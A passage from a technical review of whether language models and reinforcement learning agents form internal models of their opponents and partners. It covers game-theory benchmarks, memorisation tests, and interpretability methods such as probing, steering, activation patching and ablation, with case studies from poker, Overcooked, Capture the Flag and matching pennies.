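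The low scores may not show poor reasoning either. Zhang and Sarkar count an answer as correct if it is the best response to the opponent's most likely action, but a sensible player responds to the whole distribution of past actions. We can calculate the difference from their payoff and noise formulas for the Nash demand game, where a level-1 opponent demands 19 only about 41% of the time and often demands 18, 17 or less. Against this opponent, demanding 18, the answer scored as correct, earns about 5.9 on average, while demanding 15 earns about 10.5. A model that chose 15 for this reason would be marked three levels off.

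In the auction the gap is smaller. A level-5 opponent bids 5 about 63% of the time and usually bids higher otherwise. The "correct" bid of 6 earns about 3.0 and a bid of 7 earns about 3.9, so the better bid is one level away from the "correct" one. This fits the table, where the models are mostly within one level in the auction and almost never in the demand game. The collapse in the demand game is therefore weak evidence that models can't infer an opponent's strategy. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, 2025) proposes testing belief formation, the evaluation of actions and the final choice separately, which would help locate such errors.

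Zhang and Sarkar also recorded how often a model's chain of thought described the opponent as reasoning about the model's own choice, as in "the opponent expects me to choose X". Each model was more accurate in those trials:

| Model | Share of trials with such reasoning | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6.0% | 40.3% | 19.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 28.3% | 29.6% | 12.4% |
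| Gemma 4 | 39.3% | 20.6% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek v4 | 65.7% | 21.4% | 10.4% |

This is a correlation, and such reasoning may be more common in easier trials. Comparing the models doesn't support the idea that this reasoning improves accuracy. DeepSeek reasoned this way about eleven times as often as Sonnet, but the table implies that DeepSeek was right about 18% of the time overall and Sonnet about 21%.

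### Memorised games

The main rival explanation for good strategic play is that models remember the answers. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The model answered perfectly on textbook games, so they gave it unnamed tables of random payoffs for two players with opposed interests and asked for both players' equilibrium strategies. The model succeeded on a table if at least one of its four attempts came close to equilibrium.

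The model succeeded on 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. A simple rule, always picking the action whose worst outcome is least bad, succeeded on 72%, 74% and 28% respectively. Adding three solved examples to the prompt cut the model's success on the two-action games from 34% to 10%.

Such a model can also play without relying on memory. After Nie and colleagues trained it on solved games with two or three actions, it solved 61% of new games with five. It also solved 95% of twelve-action games made by adding actions that no sensible player would use to a three-action game, but only about 1% of ordinary twelve-action games. Some of the added actions are bad for one player only once the other player's bad actions are ruled out, so the model's success is consistent with a short chain of reasoning about the other player.

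These experiments used small models that had to answer in a strict format, so they don't show how far memory explains the play of larger ones. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) tested several larger models, including three versions of Claude Sonnet, on altered forms of the prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors. Renaming the actions hardly affected the stronger models but made Mistral Large less consistent.

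The models had more difficulty when the payoffs changed. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, a win or loss between rock and paper counted three times as much as usual. This moves the equilibrium from a third for each action to 60% scissors and 20% each for rock and paper. Many models still played each action about a third of the time. An opponent who always played paper would gain an average of about 0.67 points a round against them.

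One remedy is to use unpublished games. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala, 2026) generates strategic games by program, partly because scores on a fixed set of games are a poor guide to play in new settings. The ring game serves the same purpose, and memorized solutions can't easily explain Qwen's and DeepSeek's high scores on it. But the models may well have learned the general level-k method from their training text, and above level 3 the prompt explains the method.

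### Written notes about opponents

Language models can also write down what they think of an opponent, which seems more direct than inferring it from their choices. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 play 100 hands of poker in each of 20 sessions. In half of the sessions, the agents could keep notes between hands. Another copy then graded the notes from level 0, with nothing specific about an opponent, to level 5, where the agent describes how the opponent sees the agent.

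The notes became sophisticated within about 20 hands. One agent wrote that an opponent had adapted to its re-raises and that it should therefore call more often, which, as written, is a second-order belief. The agents without notes all scored 0, but this is little evidence of how they reasoned, because Lin and Hou graded only what agents wrote down and had forbidden these agents to write files.

Lin and Hou compared 56 descriptions of opponents with how those opponents had played. Of these, 31 (55.4%) pointed in the right direction, which is not significantly better than chance (p = 0.50). Stronger wording did correlate moderately (0.36) with larger departures from the table's average play. All the players were copies of one model, so there may have been few real differences to describe.

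The notes may still have affected play. After agents first labelled an opponent, their behaviour towards it shifted about twice as much as the behaviour of agents without notes shifted at arbitrary points, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). An agent could thus have acted on a detailed but wrong model of its opponent, and grading the notes for sophistication would not reveal the mistake.

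A chain of thought has a similar weakness as evidence. In Zhang and Sarkar's first condition, the action a model predicted in writing for its opponent nearly always fit the action the model then chose. They compared the two only where both could be clearly assigned to a level, which probably overstates the agreement. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the written steps produced the choice. Zhang and Sarkar cite earlier findings that models sometimes act on features of a prompt that their explanations never mention, or explain answers they had already chosen.

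A model's choices don't show which of several calculations led to them. Picking 18 at level 4 of the ring game rules out that a model just kept subtracting 3, but the model may have worked through each player's view in turn or applied a numerical rule without representing another player. Sohail and colleagues say they can't explain GPT-5's play at this level because OpenAI doesn't give researchers access to the model's internals. Researchers can examine the hidden states of an open model.

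## How can a model of another agent be detected inside a network?

To find an opponent model, researchers usually train a probe to read a fact about the opponent from the network's hidden states. They then alter those states and check whether the agent behaves as though the fact had changed. Most of these methods come from research on language and image models. Poupart and colleagues noted in 2025 that such work was still rare for agents trained with multi-agent reinforcement learning.

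### Training a probe

Suppose an agent plays matching pennies against opponents that show heads with probability 0.7 or 0.3, and a researcher wants to know whether its network carries the opponent's type. A probing study has four steps:

1. Choose a target variable z. Here z is 1 if the opponent favours heads and 0 if it favours tails. The researcher has to know the right answer for every game, which is easy if they built the opponents.
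2. Collect hidden states. The agent plays many games, and the researcher saves its hidden state h at the same point in each, such as just before the eleventh move. The network's weights stay fixed.
3. Fit a linear map from h to z on some of the games.
4. Test the map on games against opponents that played no part in the fitting.

With two types, the linear map is usually a logistic regression:

P(z = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + e^{−(w·h + b)})

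Fitting finds the weights w and the constant b that make the true types most probable. If the target is a number, such as the opponent's exact probability of heads, linear regression can be used instead.

Testing a probe on held-out games is easy to get wrong. Hidden states from neighbouring rounds of one game are often nearly identical, so if the researcher splits the data by round instead of by game, the probe can score well by recognising games from the fitting set. Accuracy on the fitted games is not evidence either, because a linear probe on a hidden state of 1,000 numbers can typically fit any labels for up to 1,001 games.

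### A 90% score from memory alone

Now suppose the network stores only the opponent's last ten moves, as +1 for heads and −1 for tails. If the probe gives all ten numbers the same positive weight, w·h is proportional to the number of heads minus tails, and the probe can output "favours heads" whenever this is positive. An opponent that favours heads shows six or more heads in 85.0% of ten-move runs and exactly five in 10.3%. With ties broken at random, the probe is right 90.1% of the time, and by symmetry it is equally accurate for the other type.

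The network has only kept a copy of its inputs, though, and the counting happened in the probe.

Longer games offer a partial check. After 30 moves, counting all of them identifies the other agent's type 98.8% of the time, while counting only the last ten, which a network could simply store, identifies it 90.1% of the time. A score above 90.1% would show that the network retains information from earlier rounds, though that information could just be a longer list of moves.

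### Controls

The most direct control is to fit the same kind of probe to the raw inputs, here the last ten moves. This probe also scores 90%, so the hidden state adds nothing. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) ran this check on language models in simple matrix games. The raw-input probe did nearly as well as the hidden-state probe at predicting the opponent's action probabilities, which are almost a count of past actions. It stayed near chance for the opponent's type, which couldn't be inferred by counting alone.

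Researchers also fit the probe to a network of the same design with random, untrained weights. An untrained recurrent network still carries traces of recent inputs, and the review *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that probes can read significant information from random features. Only the difference between the probe's performance on the trained network and on the untrained one can be due to training.

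A related control uses a second network trained on a task where the property is useless. Mon-Williams and colleagues made a similar comparison in their kitchen game by removing the agent's influence over its partner's job. Belinkov describes language experiments in which probes could still predict such a property, so a property that a probe can read may not have helped the network with its task.

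Two more controls deal with memorisation by the probe. In the simpler one, the researcher randomly shuffles the type labels across games. The probe should then score about 50% on unseen games, and a clearly higher score means information has leaked between the fitting and test sets.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test in which memorising pays off. They gave every English word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They call the gap between the two scores the probe's selectivity:

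selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% at identifying parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's high accuracy at identifying parts of speech was therefore much weaker evidence about the language model under study.

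In the coin game, a researcher could give each of the 1,024 possible ten-move histories a random label. A linear probe on the ten stored moves has only eleven parameters, so it would do little better than chance on this control task while still scoring 90% on the real types. The probe would be highly selective even though the network hasn't inferred anything, because control tasks can detect a probe that memorises labels but not one that works out the type itself by counting moves.

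Researchers disagree about control tasks for other reasons too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to a control task is pure memorisation, which makes it a poor match for natural language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to convey the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, instead of relying on accuracy alone. A complicated probe then counts against the claim that the network encodes the property.

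Testing the probe on new kinds of opponent, such as players who show heads with probability 0.6 or 0.9, reveals whether it has found a general measure of bias or something specific to the two original types. The ten-move store also passes this test, because counting heads works for any bias.

A better test for inference uses opponents whose action counts match but whose strategies differ. Suppose one opponent tosses a fair coin and another copies the ego agent's previous move. The researcher selects games in which each opponent has played five heads in ten moves, so the number of heads can't distinguish them. A linear probe on both players' raw moves can barely separate the two, because identifying the copycat requires comparing each of its moves with the ego agent's previous one, and a weighted sum of single moves can't make that comparison. If a linear probe on the hidden state separates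 them reliably, the network has probably made the comparison itself. An untrained network might make some of these comparisons by chance, so this test also needs the random-weight baseline.

Even a probe that passes every control doesn't show that the network uses the information. Belinkov's main criticism is that researchers train the probe separately from the network, so its accuracy shows only that the hidden states correlate with the property. He cites work by Elazar and colleagues, who erased properties such as parts of speech from a language model's hidden states and found that erasing a property with a high probe score did not necessarily hurt performance much. A low score is also inconclusive, since the network may store the property in a form that a linear probe can't read. Researchers also have to pick the property in advance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,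 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, recommends using probes to generate hypotheses and then testing them with interventions.

### Steering

In steering, the researcher adds a vector v to the hidden state while the agent is playing:

h̃ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the added vector. The vector can be the probe's weights, or the average hidden state against opponents that favour heads minus the average against those that favour tails. If adding the vector makes the agent play as though its opponent favours heads, this direction can influence behaviour.

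However, the vector may make the agent show heads without affecting any estimate of the opponent. If the agent has learned both roles, a researcher can test for this by swapping them. An agent that expects its opponent to show heads should show heads if it wins by matching and tails if it wins by mismatching. A vector that produces more heads in both roles is probably acting on the agent's own move. If the vector's effect reverses with the role, it is acting on something that works like a forecast of the opponent's move.

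If steering has no effect, the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or too small an α, or the network may hold a second copy of the estimate elsewhere. But increasing α can push the hidden state outside its normal range.

Moderate steering can leave that range too if the states lie along a curve. If the hidden states for opponents with different biases form an arc, a straight line between its ends passes through states that correspond to no opponent. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares this straight-line steering with a method that follows the curve.

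### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder partly removes the need to choose a property in advance. This separate network learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active, and they can use it to steer the network being studied.

*Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (Chojnacki, 2025) used these features to steer small language models in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. The prompts covered all 64 possible histories of three rounds. In Llama 3 8B, the average probability of defecting in the fourth round was 75% after subtracting a feature related to good and bad faith, and 47% after adding it. In Gemma 2B, a "sacrifice" feature changed the probability from 69% to 22%. A "trust"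 feature, which seems at least as relevant to the game, changed it only from 50% to 47%.

These experiments show that the features can change the model's own play, but Chojnacki didn't test whether they carry information about the opponent. A player can become more cooperative without expecting the opponent to act differently. A feature would be evidence of an opponent model if it grew more active as the opponent cooperated more and affected play in the same way as a more cooperative history does.

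A feature's label can also misdescribe the feature's effects. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature of Qwen3-1.7B that was most active on disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. When the feature was strengthened to the highest setting, the rate fell to 0% instead of rising. At half that strength, the model switched to the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. They therefore recommend steering at several strengths and comparing the results with those from random vectors that distort the hidden state equally. A feature labelled "the opponent is aggressive" might likewise be active on descriptions of aggression but cause something else.

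### Activation patching

Activation patching copies part of the hidden state from one run into another, instead of adding a constructed vector. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves part of its hidden state, inserts that part while the model processes the Colosseum sentence, and checks whether the answer moves towards "Paris". In the coin game, the researcher would copy part of the hidden state from a game against a heads-loving opponent into a game against a tails-loving one.

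A patch transfers everything that differs between the two runs at that place, including the score or the round number if the games differ in those. In the network that stores ten moves, patching the whole hidden state would copy all ten and could well change the agent's play, even though the network holds no estimate of the type.

The direction of the patch also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish patches that restore a behaviour, which show that a component is sufficient, from patches that break it, which show that a component is necessary. If a network keeps two copies of its estimate and needs only one, restoring one copy brings the behaviour back, but breaking one changes nothing. If the network needs two components together, breaking either has an effect, but restoring only one does not. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) finds that different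 ways of corrupting the input and measuring the effect can also lead to different interpretations.

To change only the opponent's type, a researcher can patch along a single direction, the unit vector v:

h̃_B = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a subspace of a network's activations can produce an effect through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. For example, suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, (x, y). x is +1 against opponents who favor heads and −1 against opponents who favor tails, but later layers ignore x. Those layers would make the agent show heads if y were 1, but y is 0 against every opponent.

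Patching the whole state from one game to the other changes only x, so the agent's move stays the same. But patching along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1), and the agent shows heads. This result would suggest that the diagonal carries the opponent's type to the agent's move, although the type doesn't affect the move in normal play. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real language model, in a layer that contributed almost nothing to the task, though other researchers dispute their interpretation.

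Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose whole-state patching as a check. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. In the example, the diagonal moves y by +1 and the direction perpendicular to it moves y by −1, so patching the whole state moves y by 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect.

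This often happens with distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that patching it produces a desired output. On the benchmark CausalGym, its median score was two to three times that of patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess in their own experiments by training the direction to match the network's normal effect instead of rewarding larger effects.

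Patches can also create hidden states that never occur in normal play. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention, including sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search, can create such states. Some are harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers, but others activate pathways that the network doesn't otherwise use. In the coin game, a patch could create a state that records three past rounds and a surplus of nine heads, which is impossible in a real game. The agent's response would then be poor evidence about its normal play.

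The software library *reward-lens* (2026) checks for this by measuring how far a patched state a lies from the mean μ of ordinary states, given their covariance Σ:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

By default it flags distances above 2. But under this formula, an ordinary state of 100 normally distributed numbers lies about 10 from the mean, so researchers should set the threshold using unpatched runs.

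### Ablation

Ablation removes something from the network to see what the agent loses. The crudest version sets part of the hidden state to zero, which may itself be an unusual value, so Heimersheim and Nanda consider replacing it with its average slightly more principled. Amnesic probing, the method behind Elazar and colleagues' result, is more selective. In its simplest form, it removes only the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe's direction w:

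h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If an agent uses an estimate of its opponent's type, ablating that estimate should hurt its play only against opponents it can exploit. In the coin game, an agent that shows whichever side came up more often in the last ten moves earns about 0.32 a round against the two biased opponents. Without any information about the type, it would earn 0. It should do as well as before against a fair coin, which it can't exploit. If the agent also stops following the rules or loses skills unrelated to opponents, the ablation has damaged more than the estimate.

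If ablation has no effect, the network may still use the information, because another component can take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of language models in which backup components replaced about 70% of the lost effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a similar problem with three features. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three filled some answers with meaningless placeholders. A strict automatic test detected these placeholders in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they used random vectors that distorted the hidden state by the same amount.

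### Circuits and causal abstraction

In circuit analysis, researchers try to trace information from the observed moves to the agent's action. They first find the components that matter, often by patching them one at a time. They then patch individual connections to see which components affect one another directly. Barez and colleagues report that circuits typically explain only 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

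Causal abstraction makes such an explanation precise enough to test. The researcher writes a small program that might describe what the network does. For the coin game it could be:

1. Let d be the number of heads minus the number of tails so far.
2. Forecast heads if d is positive and tails if d is negative.
3. Show the forecast side if matching wins, and the other side if mismatching wins.

The researcher then takes two games, one with d = +4 and one with d = −2, and copies the part of the hidden state that is thought to hold d from the first game into the second. With d = +4, the program now forecasts heads in the second game, and the network's move should change accordingly. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps, across many pairs of games, after which the network's move agrees with the program's.

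This test can distinguish a running count from a ten-move store if the researcher includes games where the two give different forecasts. Otherwise, both programs can score equally well. Suppose an opponent plays heads nine times in the first ten rounds and four times in the next ten. The running count is then 13 heads in 20, which forecasts heads, while the last ten moves favour tails.

Causal scrubbing instead tests the prediction that certain swaps make no difference. If the network relies only on d, swapping the relevant hidden states between two games with the same d but a different order of moves shouldn't change how the agent plays.

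A high score is less convincing if the researcher allowed very flexible mappings when searching for the part of the network that holds d. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues showing that a sufficiently flexible mapping can match a program even to a network with random weights. Researchers can reduce the risk of a false match by restricting the search to linear mappings and repeating it on an untrained network.

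To test for second-order beliefs, the program must also include a variable for what the opponent expects the ego agent to do. The researcher must separate this expectation from the opponent's likely move, and can do so by swapping the players' roles. An opponent that expects heads will show heads if it wins by matching and tails if it wins by mismatching. Changing the expectation inside the network should therefore shift its forecast of the opponent's move in opposite directions in the two roles, which a probe for the forecast could detect. An agent that had only learned which moves tend to follow its own runs of heads might still pass against familiar opponents, so the test should also include opponents that didn't see all of the ego agent's moves.

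The table shows which of the four claims about modelling a positive result from each method supports.

| Method | Information is present | Network computed it | Network uses it | Second-order belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | Yes | No | No | No |
| Probe with raw-input, untrained-network and matched-opponent controls | Yes | Good evidence | No | Partly, if the target is the opponent's expectation and differs from its likely move |
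| Sparse autoencoder feature | Yes, if its activity tracks the opponent | Only with the same controls as a probe | Only if steering confirms it | No, a label is not enough |
| Steering | Only if the vector also tracks the opponent | No | Yes, if the effect reverses with the role and the state stays in its normal range | Only with a vector for the opponent's expectation and the role test |
| Activation patching | Yes, if the runs differ only in the opponent | No, the patch may transfer stored moves | Yes, if the patched state is realistic and a part doesn't outdo the whole | Only if the runs differ just in the opponent's expectation |
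| Ablation | Only if a probe has identified what was removed | No | Yes, if the agent loses only its adaptation to opponents | No |
| Circuit analysis with causal abstraction | Yes | Yes, if the circuit starts from the observed moves | Yes | Yes, if the program includes the expectation and simpler programs fail |

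## Do reinforcement learning agents represent their partners and opponents?

Researchers have read information about other players from the hidden states of several reinforcement learning agents, but they have much less evidence that the agents use it. Most experiments relied on probes with only some of the necessary controls, and only a few changed a hidden state to see whether the agent then played differently.

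### Networks trained to predict an opponent

*Dynamics of Internal Models in Game Players* (Taiji and Ikegami, 1998) gives each player of an iterated prisoner's dilemma a small recurrent network. The network receives the player's own last move and is trained after every round to predict the opponent's reply. The player then uses the network to predict the opponent's replies to every possible sequence of its own next ten moves, and picks the sequence with the highest predicted score.

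One opponent played tit-for-tat, copying the player's last move. The network learned this rule perfectly, and a plot of its states looked like a diagram of the rule, with separate states for rounds after the player cooperated and after it defected. The player then cooperated for at least 100 rounds. Against a more forgiving opponent, which defected only after the player defected twice in a row, the player learned the best response, alternating between defecting and cooperating.

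These networks contained an opponent model because Taiji and Ikegami trained them to predict the opponent. They show what a model of a simple opponent can look like inside a network, but not whether training on reward alone would produce one. Researchers still train agents to predict other players. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes an agent for the same game whose network learns to predict moves and rewards, starting with 200,000 games between random players. The agent then simulates 15 rounds ahead to choose an action.

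Taiji and Ikegami also built a player with second-order beliefs, called "clever Alice". It assumes that its opponent is a predictor like the one above, so it trains a network to predict its own moves and treats that network as the opponent's model of it. When two such players met, each began by assuming that the other saw it as a tit-for-tat player, and expected to get away with an occasional defection. Cooperation soon collapsed. Both players' second-order beliefs were wrong because neither player was the simple predictor that the other assumed.

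### Which landmark will the other agents cover?

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) looked for information about other agents in networks not trained to predict them. Three agents move around a flat space with three landmarks. They do best if each covers a different landmark and they don't collide, so they have to settle who goes where without communicating.

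The agents learned with the MADDPG algorithm. Each agent chooses its actions with a network that has two hidden layers of 128 units each and no memory. During training, a second network scores those actions using the observations and actions of all three agents. During play, an agent receives only its own observation, 14 numbers that give its position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents.

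After training, the researchers recorded 4,000 episodes of 25 steps. At each step they fitted a linear probe on one agent's hidden layer to predict which landmark another agent would be covering at the end of the episode. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

This test was meaningless for the standard agents because they had permanently divided up the landmarks. In one run, agent 3 covered landmark 3 in 99% of the successful episodes, so a probe could be accurate by always predicting landmark 3, whatever the hidden state. Matiisen and colleagues therefore trained new agents and shuffled the order of the other agents in the observation before each episode, which made it hard for the agents to rely on a fixed division.

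In these agents, probes on the first hidden layer identified another agent's final landmark 50 to 70% of the time. *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), the longer journal version, reported 55 to 80%, with accuracy rising as the episode went on. Probes on the second hidden layer, which is closer to the choice of action, were less accurate, and probes on the raw observation scored close to chance.

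The probe therefore couldn't decode the same information from the input alone, but this doesn't mean that the network inferred anything hidden. The observation already contains every agent's position, and a good guess is that each agent will go to the nearest landmark. A linear probe can't calculate distances from coordinates, so it fails on the raw input even though the input contains enough information to make that guess. The first layer makes the guess easier to decode. An untrained layer might have some of the same effect, since it also turns the 14 inputs into 128 nonlinear combinations, but the researchers didn't test one.

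Chance is also too low a baseline. An agent's hidden layers encode its own target, and if all three agents go to different landmarks, that target rules out one of the three landmarks for the others. A probe that could read only the agent's own plan would then be correct about half the time. Accuracy of 80% late in the episode is well above this, but 55% is only slightly above it.

The agents also failed with unfamiliar partners. The researchers paired a trained agent with two simple agents that always went to fixed landmarks, leaving one landmark free. Agent 3 and its new partners covered all the landmarks in 78% of episodes when landmark 3 was free, but in only 5% when landmark 1 was free and 2% when landmark 2 was free. In the last two cases, agent 3 could see that its favourite landmark was occupied but still usually failed to cover the free one.

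Three changes to the training had different effects on how often the agents covered every landmark. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which they did, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | With the agents it trained with | With fixed-target agents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.2 | 31.0 |
| One network shared by all agents | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Several networks for each agent | 60.8 | 29.5 |
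| Shuffled order | 43.0 | 40.4 |

The probe results came from the agents with shuffled order, which did almost equally well with both kinds of partner. The worst failures came from the standard agents and from those with several networks each, so the two findings together don't show that agents knew where the others were going but ignored it. Both of these groups had developed favourite landmarks and so had little need for that knowledge. Tessera, Hinckeldey and Zamboni (2025), in *Remembering The Markov Property In Cooperative MARL*, argue that many cooperative agents likewise succeed by learning simple conventions that bypass both observation and memory.

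### Capture the Flag

The most thorough early probes were of agents trained on a much harder game, a version of the video game Quake III Arena in which teams try to steal each other's flags. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) trained 30 recurrent agents together on this game. The agents saw only the pixels on their screens and the game's points, and they beat strong human players.

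The researchers fitted linear probes for 200 yes-or-no facts about the game, made up of 40 questions asked about five different moments. Examples are "Do I have the flag?" and "Did I see my teammate recently?" They kept episodes separate when they split the data, and ran the same probes on an untrained agent and on one trained only against copies of itself. For the fact that both flags had been dropped away from their bases, the probe on the main agent scored 91% and the probe on the self-play agent 70%. (The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing gives 50%.)

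One unit in the network was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. After 45,000 training games, this information was spread over many units, and by about 200,000 games, a single unit carried it. Knowledge about the teammate's situation formed later than knowledge about bases and flags.

However, a teammate holding the flag is a fact about the current state of play, and the screen displays the flags' status. The researchers found that a similar unit, which tracked whether an opponent held a flag, responded partly to that display. None of the 200 facts concerned another player's strategy or skill. Two professional game testers also found a weakness consistent with the agents having fixed habits. On one unchanging map, they studied the agents' preferred routes and, after six hours, could win consistently by avoiding those routes. On maps that changed every game, they won only 25%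 of the time.

### Partners who work at different speeds

Mon-Williams and colleagues looked inside an agent for information about how good its partner is at each part of a job, which no single observation contains. They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and one can put ingredients in the pot while the other serves the soup. The agent is a recurrent network with 128 hidden units, trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. Besides moving and handling objects, the agent can choose which of the two subtasks its partner works on.

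The researchers gave each partner a separate speed for each subtask by making it wait between actions. In training, the waits ranged from 1 to 9 steps. Some test partners had waits of 0, 8 or 10 steps, which the agent had never encountered. The agent was never told the waits, so it could learn a partner's speed only by working with that partner.

With new partners, this agent made soup faster than either a network without memory or a recurrent network trained with only one partner. It also matched partners more closely to the subtask they were quicker at.

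To see what the agent stored, the researchers ran it with 46 partners in five kitchens, with 20 episodes for each combination, and fitted linear probes for the partner's speed at each subtask. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but their accuracy then rose. Final accuracy was highest for the full agent, lower for the agent trained with one partner, and lowest for an agent that had trained with varied partners but could not choose their subtask.

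The random numbers are a weaker baseline than an untrained network would be. The probes also read an average of all the hidden states up to a given step, which is a more serious problem.

Suppose the hidden state records only whether the partner has just moved. A partner that acts every second step has moved in half of the frames, and one that acts every tenth step in a tenth of them. Averaging this signal over 100 steps would give the partner's speed almost exactly, even though the network itself never estimated it. Probe accuracy would also rise during the episode, as the researchers observed. Probing the hidden state at a single step would avoid this problem.

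The probes may also have learned to recognise individual partners. The researchers fitted them on 16 of the 20 episodes for each combination and tested them on the other four, so every partner in the test data also appeared in the fitting data. With 128 hidden units and only 46 partners, a linear probe has enough parameters to learn each partner's speeds separately. A better test would leave some partners out of the fitting data.

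### Does influence create a partner model?

These problems affect all three agents, so they alone don't explain why the probes did worst on the agent without influence. Mon-Williams and colleagues attribute the poor result to a lack of pressure in training, which fits the formula for the value of knowing another agent's type.

But the same formula wrongly predicts that the agent trained with one partner should carry the least information about speed. That agent faced no uncertainty about its partner in training, so it had nothing to gain from learning to tell partners apart. Yet the probes recovered more information about speed from it than from the agent without influence.

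Differences in what the agents saw could explain this. An agent that assigns subtasks can try its partner at both and observe the results, even if it never learned to use them. For the agent without influence, the researchers switched the partner's subtask themselves, apparently once, halfway through the episode. Until then the partner had worked on only one subtask, so no network could have inferred its speed at the other. Probes that average over the two speeds would score badly for that reason alone.

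If so, the agent trained with one partner is a useful control. It was never rewarded for distinguishing partners, so any information about them that probes find in it is probably a by-product of observing their behaviour. The full agent's advantage in probe accuracy over this control is therefore better evidence that training with varied partners adds something than either agent's accuracy alone. To isolate the effect of an agent's influence on its partner, researchers could feed all the networks the same recorded episodes before probing them, so that each sees equally revealing behaviour.

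### Switched partners and blind agents

Mon-Williams and colleagues also changed the partner during an episode. In half of the training episodes for this experiment, a new partner took over at a random point. In the tests, a partner that was fast at serving replaced one that was fast at preparing ingredients after 300 of 600 steps. Soup production dropped and then recovered. The agent mostly assigned preparation before the switch and serving after it, and its hidden states moved towards those from episodes played entirely with the second type of partner.

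This is good evidence that the agent responds to its partner's abilities. It is weaker evidence that the agent stores an estimate of its partner's speed, because an agent following a simpler rule, such as assigning whichever subtask is currently holding up the soup, would also recover after a switch.

In another experiment, the researchers trained "blind" agents that could perceive only their own position, their orientation and what they were holding. The partner always prepared ingredients, but some partners acted almost entirely at random. Blind recurrent agents that had trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for a network without memory.

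Mon-Williams and colleagues describe this as partner modelling, but they report no probes of the blind agents. The lowest score is weak evidence of partner modelling, because an agent that sees only its own square needs memory just to find its way around the kitchen. The comparison with 5.8 is more relevant, though an agent could learn to check the pot and fetch an onion whenever the soup wasn't ready, without estimating its partner's competence.

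The blind agents had no control over their partner's subtask, so agents can't need influence over a partner to adapt to it. They could, however, take over some of the partner's work, which also makes it useful to know how competent the partner is.

The researchers didn't alter any hidden states in these experiments. They suggest that future work could start an agent with its final hidden state from an earlier episode and see whether it adapts faster to the same partner. Starting it with the final state from an episode with a different partner would be more revealing, because if the agent began by assigning the subtask that suited the earlier partner, the hidden state would have to be the cause.

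### Swapping one opponent for another

In *Representational Geometry of Social Inference and Generalization in a Competitive Game* (2022), Ostrow, Yang and Seo trained a recurrent network with 128 units to play matching pennies against 310 programmed opponents, with a new opponent every 150 rounds. The network received only its own last choice and whether it had won, not the identity of its opponent.

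Some opponents repeated a fixed pattern of up to six moves. Others chose at random with probabilities that depended on recent choices and results. One looked for biases in the network's past choices and exploited them.

The network adapted to a new opponent within about 20 rounds. By then, a linear probe on its hidden state could identify the opponent with 95% accuracy, rising to 100% after 50 rounds. The same probe still worked after the network had played 450 rounds against others. *Neural Representations of Opponent Strategy Support the Adaptive Behavior of Recurrent Actor-Critics* (Ostrow, 2022), a conference abstract on the same project, reports that adaptive play and a robust opponent representation tended to emerge together during training.

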